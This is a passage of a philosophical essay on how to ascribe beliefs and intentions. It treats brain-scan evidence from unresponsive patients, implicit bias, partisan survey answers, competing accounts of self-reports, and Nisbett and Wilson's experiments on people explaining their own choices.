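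The tests also missed most of the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, as only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest this is because imagining something on cue for minutes takes more attention and memory than squeezing a hand once, patients' condition fluctuates, and the analyses are deliberately strict. The results also varied between centres, from 2% to 45% of patients, and fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance.

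Whether the positive results are genuine depends on how often the tests are positive in people who aren't following any command. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues examined this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (2026). They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from hospital patients who had received no command. Seven of the analyses each called at most 7% of the patients positive, but the other three called 14% to 23% positive. The highest rate came from a 2011 method by Andrew Goldfine and colleagues, which Bodien and colleagues cite among the EEG methods behind their own study. Its rate was high because it treated related measurements from a single command as statistically independent. Once corrected, the method called fewer than 1% of new patients positive and still detected 93%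 of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting.

Gorenshtein and colleagues didn't reanalyse the 2024 patients, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 60 were false positives, and some of the 60 responded on fMRI. But the false-positive rate greatly affects what a positive result means. As a rough guide, suppose a test detects 38% of the patients who can follow commands, and a patient has a 0.5 probability of being one of them. If the test is also positive for 5% of those who can't, a positive result raises the probability to 0.88. If it is positive for 23% of them, the probability rises only to 0.62. Even with the 5% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability only to 0.39, so doctors shouldn't take it to show that the patient is unconscious.

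Some other evidence suggests that the responses aren't just noise. In *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* (2025), EEG detected responses to instructions to open and close their hands in 16 of 104 unresponsive patients, who did better in the long run than the rest. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) reports a similar result for a technique that measures blood oxygen with light shone through the skull. It detected responses in 7 of 50 patients, who were also more likely to recover well. However, a less damaged brain might be more likely both to produce such activity and to recover, even if the patient intended nothing.

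If a response is genuine, a representationalist would naturally say that the patient formed an intention, which caused the imagery, which in turn caused the activity on the scan. However, the scan detects an effect of the intention, not an inner sentence such as "I will imagine playing tennis", so it does not support Fodor's view over its rivals.

A dispositionalist can ascribe the same intention. Schwitzgebel holds that missing behaviour doesn't count against an ascription if something such as paralysis excuses it, as long as the person has the right experiences and thoughts. He thinks such excuses must have limits, since otherwise we could ascribe any belief to anyone and explain away whatever they did. He suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the ascription useless for predicting what people do. Paralysis is an acceptable excuse because it explains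 in advance why someone won't move, no matter what they want.

A patient who imagines squeezing a hand when asked but doesn't squeeze it is a less clear case. The injury may have left the intention to squeeze intact and blocked the movement, or it may prevent the patient from forming the intention at all. For a realist, there is a fact about which of these is true, but the imagery test doesn't reveal it. A dispositionalist would want to know whether the patient experiences trying and failing to move, which the test doesn't reveal either.

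The EEG results are also weak evidence of exactly what a patient intends. When Gorenshtein and colleagues compared left-hand with right-hand imagery in stroke patients, the Goldfine method detected a difference in only about a tenth of the patients, hardly more than with shuffled labels. So a positive result may show that a patient is engaging with the task without showing which movement they are imagining.

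An interpretivist can treat the brain activity as behaviour once someone knows how to read it. In a 2010 study by Martin Monti, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, one patient answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and walking around at home for the other, and got five out of six right. Imagining tennis when instructed does not by itself communicate anything, but a patient who can use it to answer questions can also make a promise or refuse treatment, which an expressivist can count as a commitment.

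The unresponsive patients are a serious problem for anyone who identifies intentions with dispositions to move. They are less useful for deciding between realism and dispositionalism, because both views can treat the scan as evidence of what a patient is thinking and doing. Whether a sign counts as inner or behavioural also depends partly on the equipment. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) reports that software found voluntary movements in patients who had seemed not to move.

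### Rival verdicts on the driver who forgot

We can notice a conflict between what people say and what they do without scanning their brains. Ann is driving towards a bridge, yet if a passenger asked, she would say it was closed. Schwitzgebel compares five ways of describing people like her, although most defenders of these descriptions had slightly different examples in mind.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Ann believes the bridge is closed and that only habit takes her towards it. Gendler calls such automatic tendencies "aliefs". Zimmerman points out that it would be inappropriate to call Ann ignorant or to try to persuade her with arguments. David Hunter gives more weight to conduct, and thinks that people can have beliefs they would reject as false. Brie Gertler would say that Ann has two contradictory beliefs. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom argues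 that a person's confidence can change sharply with context, so Ann might be sure of the closure when she reads the email and much less sure on the road. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that Ann is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed.

Gendler sides with judgement mainly on the grounds that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs don't. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* identifies a similar motive, the thought that beliefs are intelligent states and that only language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to produce them. But habits can be intelligent too. Schwitzgebel notes that when he starts parking in a new place, he may immediately begin walking there after work without thinking about it. And people often hold on to what they say they believe despite strong evidence against it.

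Schwitzgebel's main objection to the shifting view is that we can't use it to determine what someone believes while they are thinking about something else. We can say that a sleeping woman believes Paris is in France without checking what situation she is in. Rowbottom could accommodate this by describing her in terms of her usual level of confidence, but then the view would no longer be only about particular moments.

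Most of these verdicts fit the facts about Ann equally well, and the passenger's question doesn't help us choose between them. A representationalist will say that the question made a stored belief available, Rowbottom that it changed the context, and Schwitzgebel that it brought out a disposition she already had. There was a hidden fact about whether she still had the information, but once we know that she had it, and when she would and wouldn't use it, there seems to be no further belief to find.

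Psychologists disagree about the age at which children learn, for instance, that objects still exist when nobody can see them. Some think the tests that suggest an early age are too easy to count, and others think the tests that suggest a late age are too hard. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that both sides seem to assume the child acquires the belief at a single moment. If the relevant dispositions build up unevenly over months, several equally good tests should give different ages.

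### Sincere egalitarians

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised when one of them writes an excellent essay than when another student does, and her grading is biased against them. She may know all this about herself and try to change.

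Ann's lapse ends when she sees the bridge, but Juliet's conflict lasts for years, so how we describe it matters more. On Mandelbaum's view, she has two contradictory beliefs, and each causes some of what she does. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* considers a bleaker possibility, that all beliefs are unconscious and people know their own only by interpreting themselves. Someone like Juliet might then have only the biased belief, and be wrong about herself when she says otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing in equality and not believing in it, but he allows that a simple yes or no can be good enough for some purposes. Someone organising a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a Black student advising another about Juliet's course might fairly say that she doesn't.

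Schwitzgebel gives a moral reason for not taking people like Juliet at their word. If we counted the views people endorse as their real attitudes, they could think well of themselves no matter how they treated others. This is a good reason to care about how Juliet grades essays, but it isn't evidence about why she grades them that way.

Better evidence would come from changing the supposed hidden belief. If tests of implicit bias measure a belief that causes biased behaviour, changing people's scores should change how they behave. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change such scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019). They found that many of the procedures changed scores slightly, but found no evidence that this led to changes in behaviour. Most of the studies involved a single short session, so a longer programme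 might change behaviour. For now, the result counts against treating a test score as a measure of a hidden belief.

Schwitzgebel argues that implicit biases respond to experience, citing a 2009 study in which people exposed to Barack Obama's presidential campaign showed much less bias. That result now looks doubtful, because Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek (2010) found that the implicit bias scores of several hundred thousand people barely changed during the campaign and the start of the presidency. Their finding gives some support to Gendler's view that automatic responses are less sensitive to evidence than judgements are, though responses to one famous politician may not be much evidence about people in general.

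An experiment could help decide between two stored beliefs and a mixed pattern. Suppose Juliet reads a good summary of the case for equality just before she starts grading. If her grades, her surprise at good essays and her expectations of new students all became less biased together, and later slipped back together, a single state would seem to have become active and then inactive, as Mandelbaum's idea of separately stored beliefs suggests. If careful grading improved her grades but not her surprise, and meeting more students changed her surprise but not her grades, she would have several habits with no single biased belief behind them. Nobody has shown that all people like Juliet are the same in this respect.

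### Paying partisans to be right

In surveys in the United States, Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may believe different things, or some of them may be supporting their side instead of reporting what they believe, which political scientists call expressive responding. One way to test for it is to pay people for correct answers, so that they expect to earn less if they give an answer they don't believe.

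John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues rewarded people for answering factual questions about politics correctly in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In one experiment, a chance to win a prize reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In another, small payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60%, and also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" reduced it by about 80%. These last two reductions would shrink a gap of 20 percentage points to about 8 and 4 points. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna also found, in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), that paying for accuracy narrowed the gap in what partisans said about the economy.

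Payment probably reveals what some people believed all along. But it also gives people a reason to guess what the researchers will count as correct, or to think harder and perhaps work out an answer they didn't have before. The effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many people had no firm belief to hide, and gave the answer that flattered their party when they didn't know the correct one.

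*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, 2018) reports a clearer case of insincerity. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which photograph showed more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Some of the 15% may have misread the question or answered carelessly, but it is hard to believe that many saw a bigger crowd. Representationalists and dispositionalists would both deny that these voters believed what they said. A representationalist would say that they had stored the right answer and chose not to give it. A dispositionalist would expect them to act on the right answer if, say, they were looking for an empty spot to stand in.

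Later studies suggest that such cases are less typical than the first payment experiments implied. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let people look up information before answering, and found that payment reduced partisan differences in the answers only modestly. Payment did not change which sources people chose, and those choices matched their ordinary web browsing. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair, in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), used several methods to discourage insincere answers about whether fraud decided that election. They found little sign that insincerity explained why so many Republicans said it had.

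Peterson and Iyengar's results are more useful to a dispositionalist than another set of paid answers, because they include something people do as well as what they say. If someone says that an election was stolen, reads news that agrees, and expects the next one to be stolen too, there is good reason to ascribe the belief on either reading. There is good reason not to ascribe it if they would readily bet against the claim and are surprised when anyone takes it seriously. Many people will be in between, repeating the claim among friends but rarely letting it affect their plans. A representationalist can look for what these people have stored, but for a dispositionalist this description of them may already be complete.

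Some answers don't reflect a settled belief. In *Measuring Misperceptions?* (2023), Graham found that people who claimed to be completely certain of false statements, including some about vaccines and climate change, often gave a different answer when asked again later. A stored belief or a stable disposition should produce much the same answer each time unless something has changed the person's mind. Pollsters can check whether answers are stable by asking the same people again after a few weeks, without paying for correct answers.

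## What a self-report does: detect, interpret, express or commit

In March Ann tells her sister, "I intend to resign." In September she is still in the same job. She may have lied, changed her mind, lost her nerve, or never really intended to leave. How strongly her statement supported the claim that she intended to resign depends partly on what she was doing when she made it. She may have been reporting a state she had detected in herself, inferring her intention from evidence, expressing the intention directly, or committing herself to leaving.

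People normally accept statements like Ann's without asking for support. The Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within* (2025) points out that if a friend says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, you might ask why she thinks so, but it would be pedantic to ask how she knows that she thinks so. This special standing is called first-person authority. It doesn't cover lies or make anyone infallible. It is puzzling because people can usually say what they believe or intend without consulting evidence, and this seems to add to their authority, as Moran observes in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004). On most other subjects, people lose credibility when they admit they have no evidence.

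The simplest explanation is that Ann's sister defers to her because Ann knows her own mind better than her sister does. The *Introduction* to a collection of papers on self-knowledge calls this approach reductionist and contrasts it with accounts on which the speaker's authority has a practical source, such as her right to make up her own mind.

### Detecting a state

David Armstrong, who held that mental states are states of the brain, described introspection as the brain scanning itself. He argued that the scanning must be distinct from the state it scans, because a mental state cannot be aware of itself. If they are distinct, either can occur without the other, so introspection can be mistaken.

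In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich assume that people have belief and desire boxes like Fodor's, though they don't insist that the representations in them resemble sentences. They propose that a Monitoring Mechanism copies a representation from the Belief Box, inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. It does much the same for desires and intentions. If Ann has stored an intention to resign, the mechanism gives her the belief that she intends to resign, and she can then tell her sister.

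The mechanism only detects states. To explain why she wants to leave, or to predict what she would do if her boss offered her a raise, Ann has to use the same general knowledge of psychology that she uses to understand other people. So she could be right about what she intends and badly wrong about why. Nichols and Stich account in this way for experiments in which people explain their own behaviour wrongly.

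Their main argument is that people can sit still, showing no relevant behaviour, and say in detail what they are thinking. They also cite clinical cases in which people seem to have trouble recognising their own thoughts or intentions but can still understand other people's. These cases are suggestive, but it is hard to isolate a single mechanism in a disorder as complex as schizophrenia.

On this account, Ann has authority because her mechanism is reliable and her sister has no similar access to Ann's mind. Like an instrument reading, Ann's report is wrong if the mechanism misfires, and we should stop trusting it if we learn that she would keep reporting the intention after losing it.

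### Reading oneself

Ryle thought that people find out about themselves in the same ways, in principle, as they find out about others. He allowed that people usually have more information about themselves, but took this to be a difference of degree. A review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls Carruthers Ryle's heir in this respect.

According to Carruthers, people understand their own minds with the same capacity they use to understand other people's. They have access to what they perceive, feel, picture and say silently to themselves, but no direct access to their beliefs, judgements or intentions. Suppose that, after a bad meeting, the words "That's it, I'm leaving" run through Ann's head. She feels her jaw tighten, remembers looking at job adverts on Sunday, and concludes that she intends to resign. She has to interpret because the same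 silent words could come from a decision, a wish or a bad mood. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) explains that Carruthers takes this process to be fast and unconscious, so Ann wouldn't notice that she had interpreted anything.

The joke about the behaviourists is therefore a weak objection to Carruthers. It works against the view that we learn about ourselves only from our outward behaviour, which Nichols and Stich call "crazy" and doubt anyone holds. They complain that people who add another source of information never say what it is, but inner speech and imagery are a clear answer.

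*How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares this account with three others, all of which allow some introspection of propositional attitudes. Carruthers's main evidence is that people sometimes attribute thoughts to themselves that they almost certainly never had, making the same kinds of mistake as they make about others. He sets this out in a 2011 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*. Defenders of introspection reply that people both introspect and interpret themselves. The reply is fair, because such mistakes can show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. To show that they always do, Carruthers needs evidence about cases where people are right about their own thoughts.

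If Carruthers is right, Ann is well placed to judge her own mind, but others may sometimes judge it better. A sister who has heard her threaten to leave every March for six years may interpret the latest outburst more accurately than Ann does. We would have reason to discount Ann's report if the cues available to her would have led her to the same conclusion whether or not she had the intention.

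### Voicing a state

Expressivists about self-reports hold that Ann's "I intend to resign" comes directly from her intention, as starting to clear her desk would, without her first forming a belief about that intention. Wittgenstein suggested that children learn to say that something hurts in place of crying, and when a child falls over and cries, nobody asks how he knows he is in pain. *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind* (Byrne 2011) gives other examples of natural expressions, such as yawning when tired or reaching for a beer when one wants it. Expressivism about ascriptions to others is a separate view, about what Ann's sister does in saying "Ann intends to resign".

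The simplest expressive view, that self-reports are neither true nor false, like yawns, is hard to accept. If Ann's sister says in March that Ann intends to resign, the sister is either right or wrong. Ann can also say in September that she intended to resign in March. Moran argues that it would be very odd if Ann were the one person who couldn't state that fact in March.

In *Speaking My Mind*, Bar-On avoids this problem by separating what a sentence means from what a speaker does with it. On her neo-expressivist view, "I intend to resign" is true if the speaker intends to resign and false otherwise, just as the sister's sentence is. Ann's act is special because she uses the sentence to express her intention directly, much as a frown expresses displeasure. David Finkelstein combines a similar view of self-reports with an account of consciousness, on which a state is conscious if the person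 can express it simply by ascribing it to herself. Someone who learns from a therapist that he is angry with his brother may be able to report the anger sincerely but not to express it in this way.

An expressivist can explain why it sounds odd to ask Ann how she knows. She hasn't based her statement on a judgement about herself, so no such judgement can have gone wrong. But expressions can mislead. A nervous patient in a dentist's chair may cry "That hurts!" before the drill touches the tooth, expressing fear in words about pain. Likewise, Ann may have expressed frustration in words about an intention. We should discount her words if something other than an intention prompted them, such as a wish to impress her sister.

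Critics ask whether this explains how Ann *knows* what she intends, since a yawn can express tiredness without being knowledge of it. Bar-On and Wright (2023) debate this objection in *Expression and Self-Knowledge*. Bar-On defends neo-expressivism against it, while Crispin Wright prefers a pluralist account. Wright's approach is attractive partly because "I intend to resign" differs from "My tooth hurts" in that people can weigh reasons for and against resigning, which they can't do with having a toothache.

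### Answering by looking at the world

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as if they had asked whether there will be one. You think about armies and treaties, not about yourself. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), Wright's review of a later book by Byrne, quotes the passage in full. Philosophers call this transparency, because you seem to look through the question about your belief to a question about the world. It is puzzling because the two questions are about different things. A war could come even if you don't expect one, so it is unclear how thinking about armies could tell you what you believe.

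Byrne's solution is that people follow a simple rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. You can follow the rule only if you take p to be true, and then you already believe p, so your conclusion about yourself is correct even if you are wrong about p. The rule works even though it looks like terrible reasoning, since the fact that it is raining in Lima is no evidence that you believe it is. Stoljar (2019) instead derives Evans's observation from two more general ideas. One is that rationality requires people in a conscious state, under suitable conditions, to believe that they are in it. The other is about how having a conscious belief is connected to attending to the world.

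All of the accounts so far can accommodate transparency. If Nichols and Stich are right, thinking about war retrieves your belief or leads you to form one, and the Monitoring Mechanism then copies it. For Carruthers, your thinking ends with something like a silent "probably not", which you interpret as your opinion. An expressivist can say that your answer expresses a view about war, which is why you reached it by thinking about war.

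You can't always answer a question about your own mind by considering a question about the world. Nichols and Stich use Alvin Goldman's example of being asked whether you hope that your team won yesterday, which you can't answer by considering whether it won. They add that no question about the world could replace "What are you thinking about?" or "What are you going to do?" They are right about stray thoughts, but intentions are less clear. Ann can treat "What are you going to do?" as a request for a prediction, but she can also answer it by considering whether to resign.

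When someone answers a question about their beliefs by thinking about the subject rather than examining their own mind, the answer is better evidence of what they think once asked than of what they thought before. If a passenger had asked Ann whether she believed the bridge was closed, her "yes" would have been true by the time she said it, but weak evidence of what was guiding her driving a minute earlier.

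### Making up one's mind

Moran bases an account of authority on this second way of answering. He distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and Ann answers it by discovering an intention she already had. "What am I going to do now?" is usually deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. When she weighs the rent, her boss and her chances of finding other work, and concludes that she should go, she settles what she intends and needs no further evidence about herself. Moran calls a statement made in this way an avowal. Unlike the simplest expressivists, he holds that an avowal still describes the speaker.

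Ann then has authority because the decision is hers. Her sister can advise or predict, but she can't make up Ann's mind for her. Moran illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. His friends can treat the resolution as evidence of what he will do, but for him it lasts only as long as he stands by it. If he too treats it as evidence, he finds only a record of broken resolutions and starts to reconsider whether to gamble.

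McGeer emphasises what happens after the report. Having said that she intends to resign, Ann can make her conduct fit her words by writing the letter, and no observer can make a report about her true in that way. Her listeners presume that she is right, but they may stop if her conduct keeps contradicting her. Annalisa Coliva distinguishes beliefs and desires that are dispositions from those that are commitments, and thinks that sincerely ascribing a commitment to oneself can bring it into being. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021), a symposium on a book by Akeel Bilgrami, draws a similar distinction. A "desire to smoke" may be an urge or the person's view that she ought to smoke, and someone can have the urge but reject it.

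*Expressing First-Person Authority* combines commitment with expression. On its account, someone who ascribes an attitude to herself normally expresses her authority to determine that attitude, and others are justified in trusting her because only she has this authority.

The commitment view explains well why Ann's sister can complain in September. But Moran's account seems to make people deliberate too much. If Ann decided last week to resign, she can report that intention without weighing the rent again. If she did weigh it again, she might reach a different answer and so fail to report the intention she had. Coliva and Bilgrami's distinction lets us say that people have special authority over their commitments but can be quite bad judges of their own dispositions. Juliet, the professor who argues sincerely for racial equality, can commit herself to it with full authority, but she has no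 such authority over how she will react to a good essay by a Black student.

### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence can be true of someone who couldn't sensibly assert it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is true of anyone indoors who is unaware of the rain, and "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is true of anyone who wrongly thinks it is raining. Nobody can sensibly even think either sentence silently, so the problem isn't just that it would confuse a listener.

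A little logic explains part of this. Write Bp for "I believe that p", and assume that anyone who believes two things together also believes each one. Then anyone who believes the first sentence satisfies

B(p and not-Bp) → Bp and B(not-Bp)

Anyone who believes the sentence "p, but I don't believe p" believes p, which makes the second half false. The sentence could be true of her, but not while she believes it. Anyone who believes "I believe p, but p is false" believes that p is false. If she is also right that she believes p, she has contradictory beliefs.

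This explains why such thoughts go wrong, but not why they are so hard to have. On a detection account, nothing seems to stop Ann from seeing the rain while her scanner detects no belief about it. She would then have good evidence for both halves of the sentence. Nichols and Stich could reply that this would be a rare fault, and that their mechanism is meant to explain how people get information about their beliefs, not what makes a combination of thoughts irrational. That seems right, but they would then be conceding that detection doesn't fully explain sincere self-reports.

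Carruthers can make the same reply, and his account also fits some cases where the sentence isn't absurd. Moran describes a woman in therapy who becomes convinced, from her dreams and behaviour, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she thinks about what he did, she finds no betrayal. She could sensibly say, "I believe that he betrayed me, but he didn't." She has interpreted herself correctly and still doesn't endorse the belief.

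The simplest expressivist can easily explain the absurd cases. If "I don't believe that it is raining" only voices a denial of rain, Moore's first sentence contradicts itself. But Geach's objection applies here too, since one can sensibly say "Suppose it is raining and I don't believe it." Bar-On can say that the sentence is consistent, but that a speaker who asserts it expresses two opposed states of mind at once. On the commitment view, the speaker commits herself to p and disowns that commitment at the same time. Coliva's distinction also accounts for the woman in therapy, who disowns a commitment but admits to a disposition.

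Moore's paradox therefore favours expression and commitment as accounts of ordinary statements of belief, though it doesn't show that people lack a monitoring mechanism or never interpret themselves. It is less useful for intention. "I will resign, but I don't intend to" makes sense if Ann says it because she expects her boss to force her out. "I intend to resign, but I won't" sounds strange, but a friend might recognise that she is being honest about her weak will.

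### Why Ann is still at her desk

The four accounts give different advice to someone deciding how much to rely on Ann's words.

| Account | Where her authority comes from | What makes her report wrong | What kind of evidence it is | What would discredit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | A reliable mechanism that only she has | The mechanism registers an intention she lacks | An instrument reading | Signs that the reading doesn't depend on the intention |
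| Self-interpretation | More evidence about herself, including inner speech | She misreads that evidence | The opinion of a well-placed witness | Signs that misleading cues produced it |
| Expression | The intention prompts the words without a judgement in between | Her words express something else | A symptom of the state | Another cause for the words |
| Commitment | The decision is hers to make | She hasn't made up her mind, or hides what she decided | An undertaking, with her effort behind it | Insincerity, or a record of ignoring such undertakings |

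Suppose first that Ann drafted a resignation letter in April but tore it up in May, when her mother fell ill and she needed the salary. On every account, her report in March that she intended to resign was true, and she later changed her mind. Her not resigning would be evidence against the earlier intention only if nothing explained the change.

Now suppose that Ann wrote no letter, applied for no jobs, and looked surprised in September when her sister mentioned what she had said in March. For Nichols and Stich, either the mechanism misfired or the intention faded soon afterwards, and we can't tell which without better evidence about March. Carruthers would suspect that Ann mistook an angry thought for a decision, as her sister might have done if she had overheard it. Bar-On could say that Ann expressed her anger in the wrong words. What Ann said in March was false in all of these cases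 except the one where the intention faded.

On the commitment view, Ann's statement that she intended to resign may well have been true. If she had weighed the matter and made up her mind, she did intend to resign, and the fault lies in what she did afterwards. Her sister could then reasonably ask her either to resign or to take back what she said, which would be strange to ask of a faulty instrument. But someone who never takes a step towards what she says she intends, and doesn't notice this, probably hasn't made up her mind. McGeer's version allows for this most easily, since it makes Ann's authority depend partly on living up to what she says.

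In a third case, Ann insists all year that she doesn't intend to leave, while she updates her CV, turns down long projects and trains a colleague to do her job. On the first two accounts, she may have an intention she hasn't noticed. Expressivists can allow this too, since people can have states they don't express in words. Moran would say that if she has such an intention, she can learn of it only from the evidence, as her sister could, until she considers whether to leave and either adopts the intention or gives it up.

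### Which accounts fit which readings of belief

The question of what a self-report does is separate from the question of what a belief or intention is, and most combinations of answers are open. Representationalism fits naturally with the view that self-reports detect mental states, because a stored representation gives the detecting mechanism something to copy. But Carruthers also thinks that beliefs are real internal states, and denies only that we have direct access to them. A realist can also be an expressivist about self-reports. If Ann's intention to resign is an inner cause of her conduct, it may cause her to say "I intend to resign" without first causing her to believe that she has the intention, just as it may cause her to write the letter. Her words would then be evidence of the intention because it caused them.

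Dispositionalists have more trouble treating self-reports as detection. If intending to resign consists in what Ann would do, feel and think in many situations, most of them imaginary, no mechanism can read the whole pattern off her present state. A mechanism might register whatever in her brain underlies the pattern, and that would often be good enough. Self-interpretation fits better, since Ann can judge the pattern from samples, as others do. Expression fits too, because a readiness to say "I intend to resign" is one of the dispositions that make up the intention, so her report would be part of what it is evidence for. For an interpretivist, her report is one more piece of conduct that a good interpretation has to make sense of, though usually an important one.

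Non-realists have choices as well. A fictionalist can say that Ann extends the metaphor of inner notes to her own case. Posłajko, a minimal non-realist, could accept any account that doesn't require Ann to detect a separate inner cause. An expressivist who takes ascriptions to others to be about commitments will naturally say the same about self-reports, but doesn't have to. One could hold others to commitments and still voice one's own states directly. Eliminativists have to say that Ann's report is false, whatever she was doing in making it, but they still have to explain why she made it.

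The two accounts still conflict on one point: detection requires the state to exist before the report, whereas on Coliva's account a report can sometimes create the state. Each could be right about different occasions. Ann may be detecting a decision when she tells her sister about something she decided last week, but not when she decides in mid-sentence.

### Treating reports as data

Dennett's method for studying consciousness, heterophenomenology, lets an investigator use self-reports without first deciding how they work. As *Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) describes it, the investigator records what people say, interprets the sounds as speech, and compiles a catalogue of what each person believes about her own experience. This catalogue describes the world as it seems to her, and the investigator treats it much as a reader treats a novel, without asking at this stage whether it is true.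 Any theory must then explain why she has these beliefs, which may or may not be because they are correct.

People who compare two drawings of an object seen from different angles say that they rotate one of them in their minds. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people took rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Dennett points out that nobody would have needed this experiment if psychologists simply believed what people said. Psychologists continued to argue after the experiment about whether people really rotate an image.

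David Chalmers objects that most scientists are less neutral than this. They accept reports as a guide to experience unless they have a specific reason for doubt, an approach that Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Dennett challenged them to name an experiment that their approach allows and his forbids, and Chalmers agreed that there is none. The difference still matters when other evidence is weak, because a scientist who trusts reports by default will accept a report that a neutral scientist would not yet accept.

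Dennett admits that his neutrality would be creepy in ordinary life. He imagines someone bursting into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, and he responds by writing down that the subject believes the building is on fire. Ann tells her sister that she intends to resign so that her sister will stop counting on that salary for their shared rent. If her sister only noted that Ann says she intends to resign, she would be making the same mistake. These examples suggest that the method leaves out part of what people do with self-reports, though they are no objection to using it in a laboratory.

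The method is also less neutral than it looks when applied to intentions. An investigator who writes down "Ann believes that she intends to resign" has assumed that Ann's words express a belief about herself. Nichols, Stich and Carruthers would agree, but Bar-On might say that the words express the intention directly, and Moran that they settle what she intends. Dennett says that the raw data are the uninterpreted utterances, and an investigator comparing the four accounts should start with those. The investigator could then try to vary one thing at a time. If Ann's report changed with the cues she had about herself while her plans stayed the same, that would support Carruthers. If it followed her plans even when the cues suggested otherwise, that would count against him, but it would not decide between detection, expression and commitment. That would require finding out whether Ann forms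 a belief about her intention before she speaks, and whether saying it aloud makes her more likely to resign.

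## Experiments on self-reports and what each reading makes of them

Suppose Ann says she intends to resign because she is badly paid. She could be wrong about the cause, if a quarrel with her boss actually made her want to leave, or about the intention, if she was only expressing frustration. Or she might have had no such intention until she said so and began defending it to her sister, in which case her report produced the intention it describes. Experiments bear on all three possibilities, but evidence that people get causes wrong is weak evidence that they get their intentions wrong.

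### The reasons people gave for choosing stockings

Jenson's example of the shoppers and the identical stockings comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Asked which pair was the best quality, the 52 shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

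These shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they may have been right about what they thought. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers tend to put off choosing until they have seen everything, which favours whatever they see last. If this made the last pair seem to have a finer knit, a shopper who mentioned the knit had a false belief about the stockings, but she could still be right that this belief led to her choice. She just wouldn't know that the viewing order had produced the belief. An experimenter could test this by having people rate the knit of every pair before choosing. If the last pair got no higher ratings but people still chose it, they probably made up the reason afterwards.

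The question "Why did you choose it?" is also ambiguous and can be about what caused the choice or what justifies it. A shopper who thought she was justifying her choice gave a sensible answer, because a fine knit is a good reason to think well of a pair of stockings and being on the right is not. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. That seems fair, since Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They deny only that people can observe the processes that lead from a stimulus to a response.

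They hold that people explain their own responses as an observer would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a response. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed how such facts would affect such judgements.

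The readers' reports correlated strongly with the observers' guesses (0.77 to 0.99). On intelligence, both groups were almost exactly right about what had affected the readers' judgements. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the real effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

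This is a good standard, but the experiment applies it crudely. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so an observed correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averages also can't show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. If the coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly even if the averages showed no effect. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the original analysis used the wrong statistical tests, and their reanalysis found that readers had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

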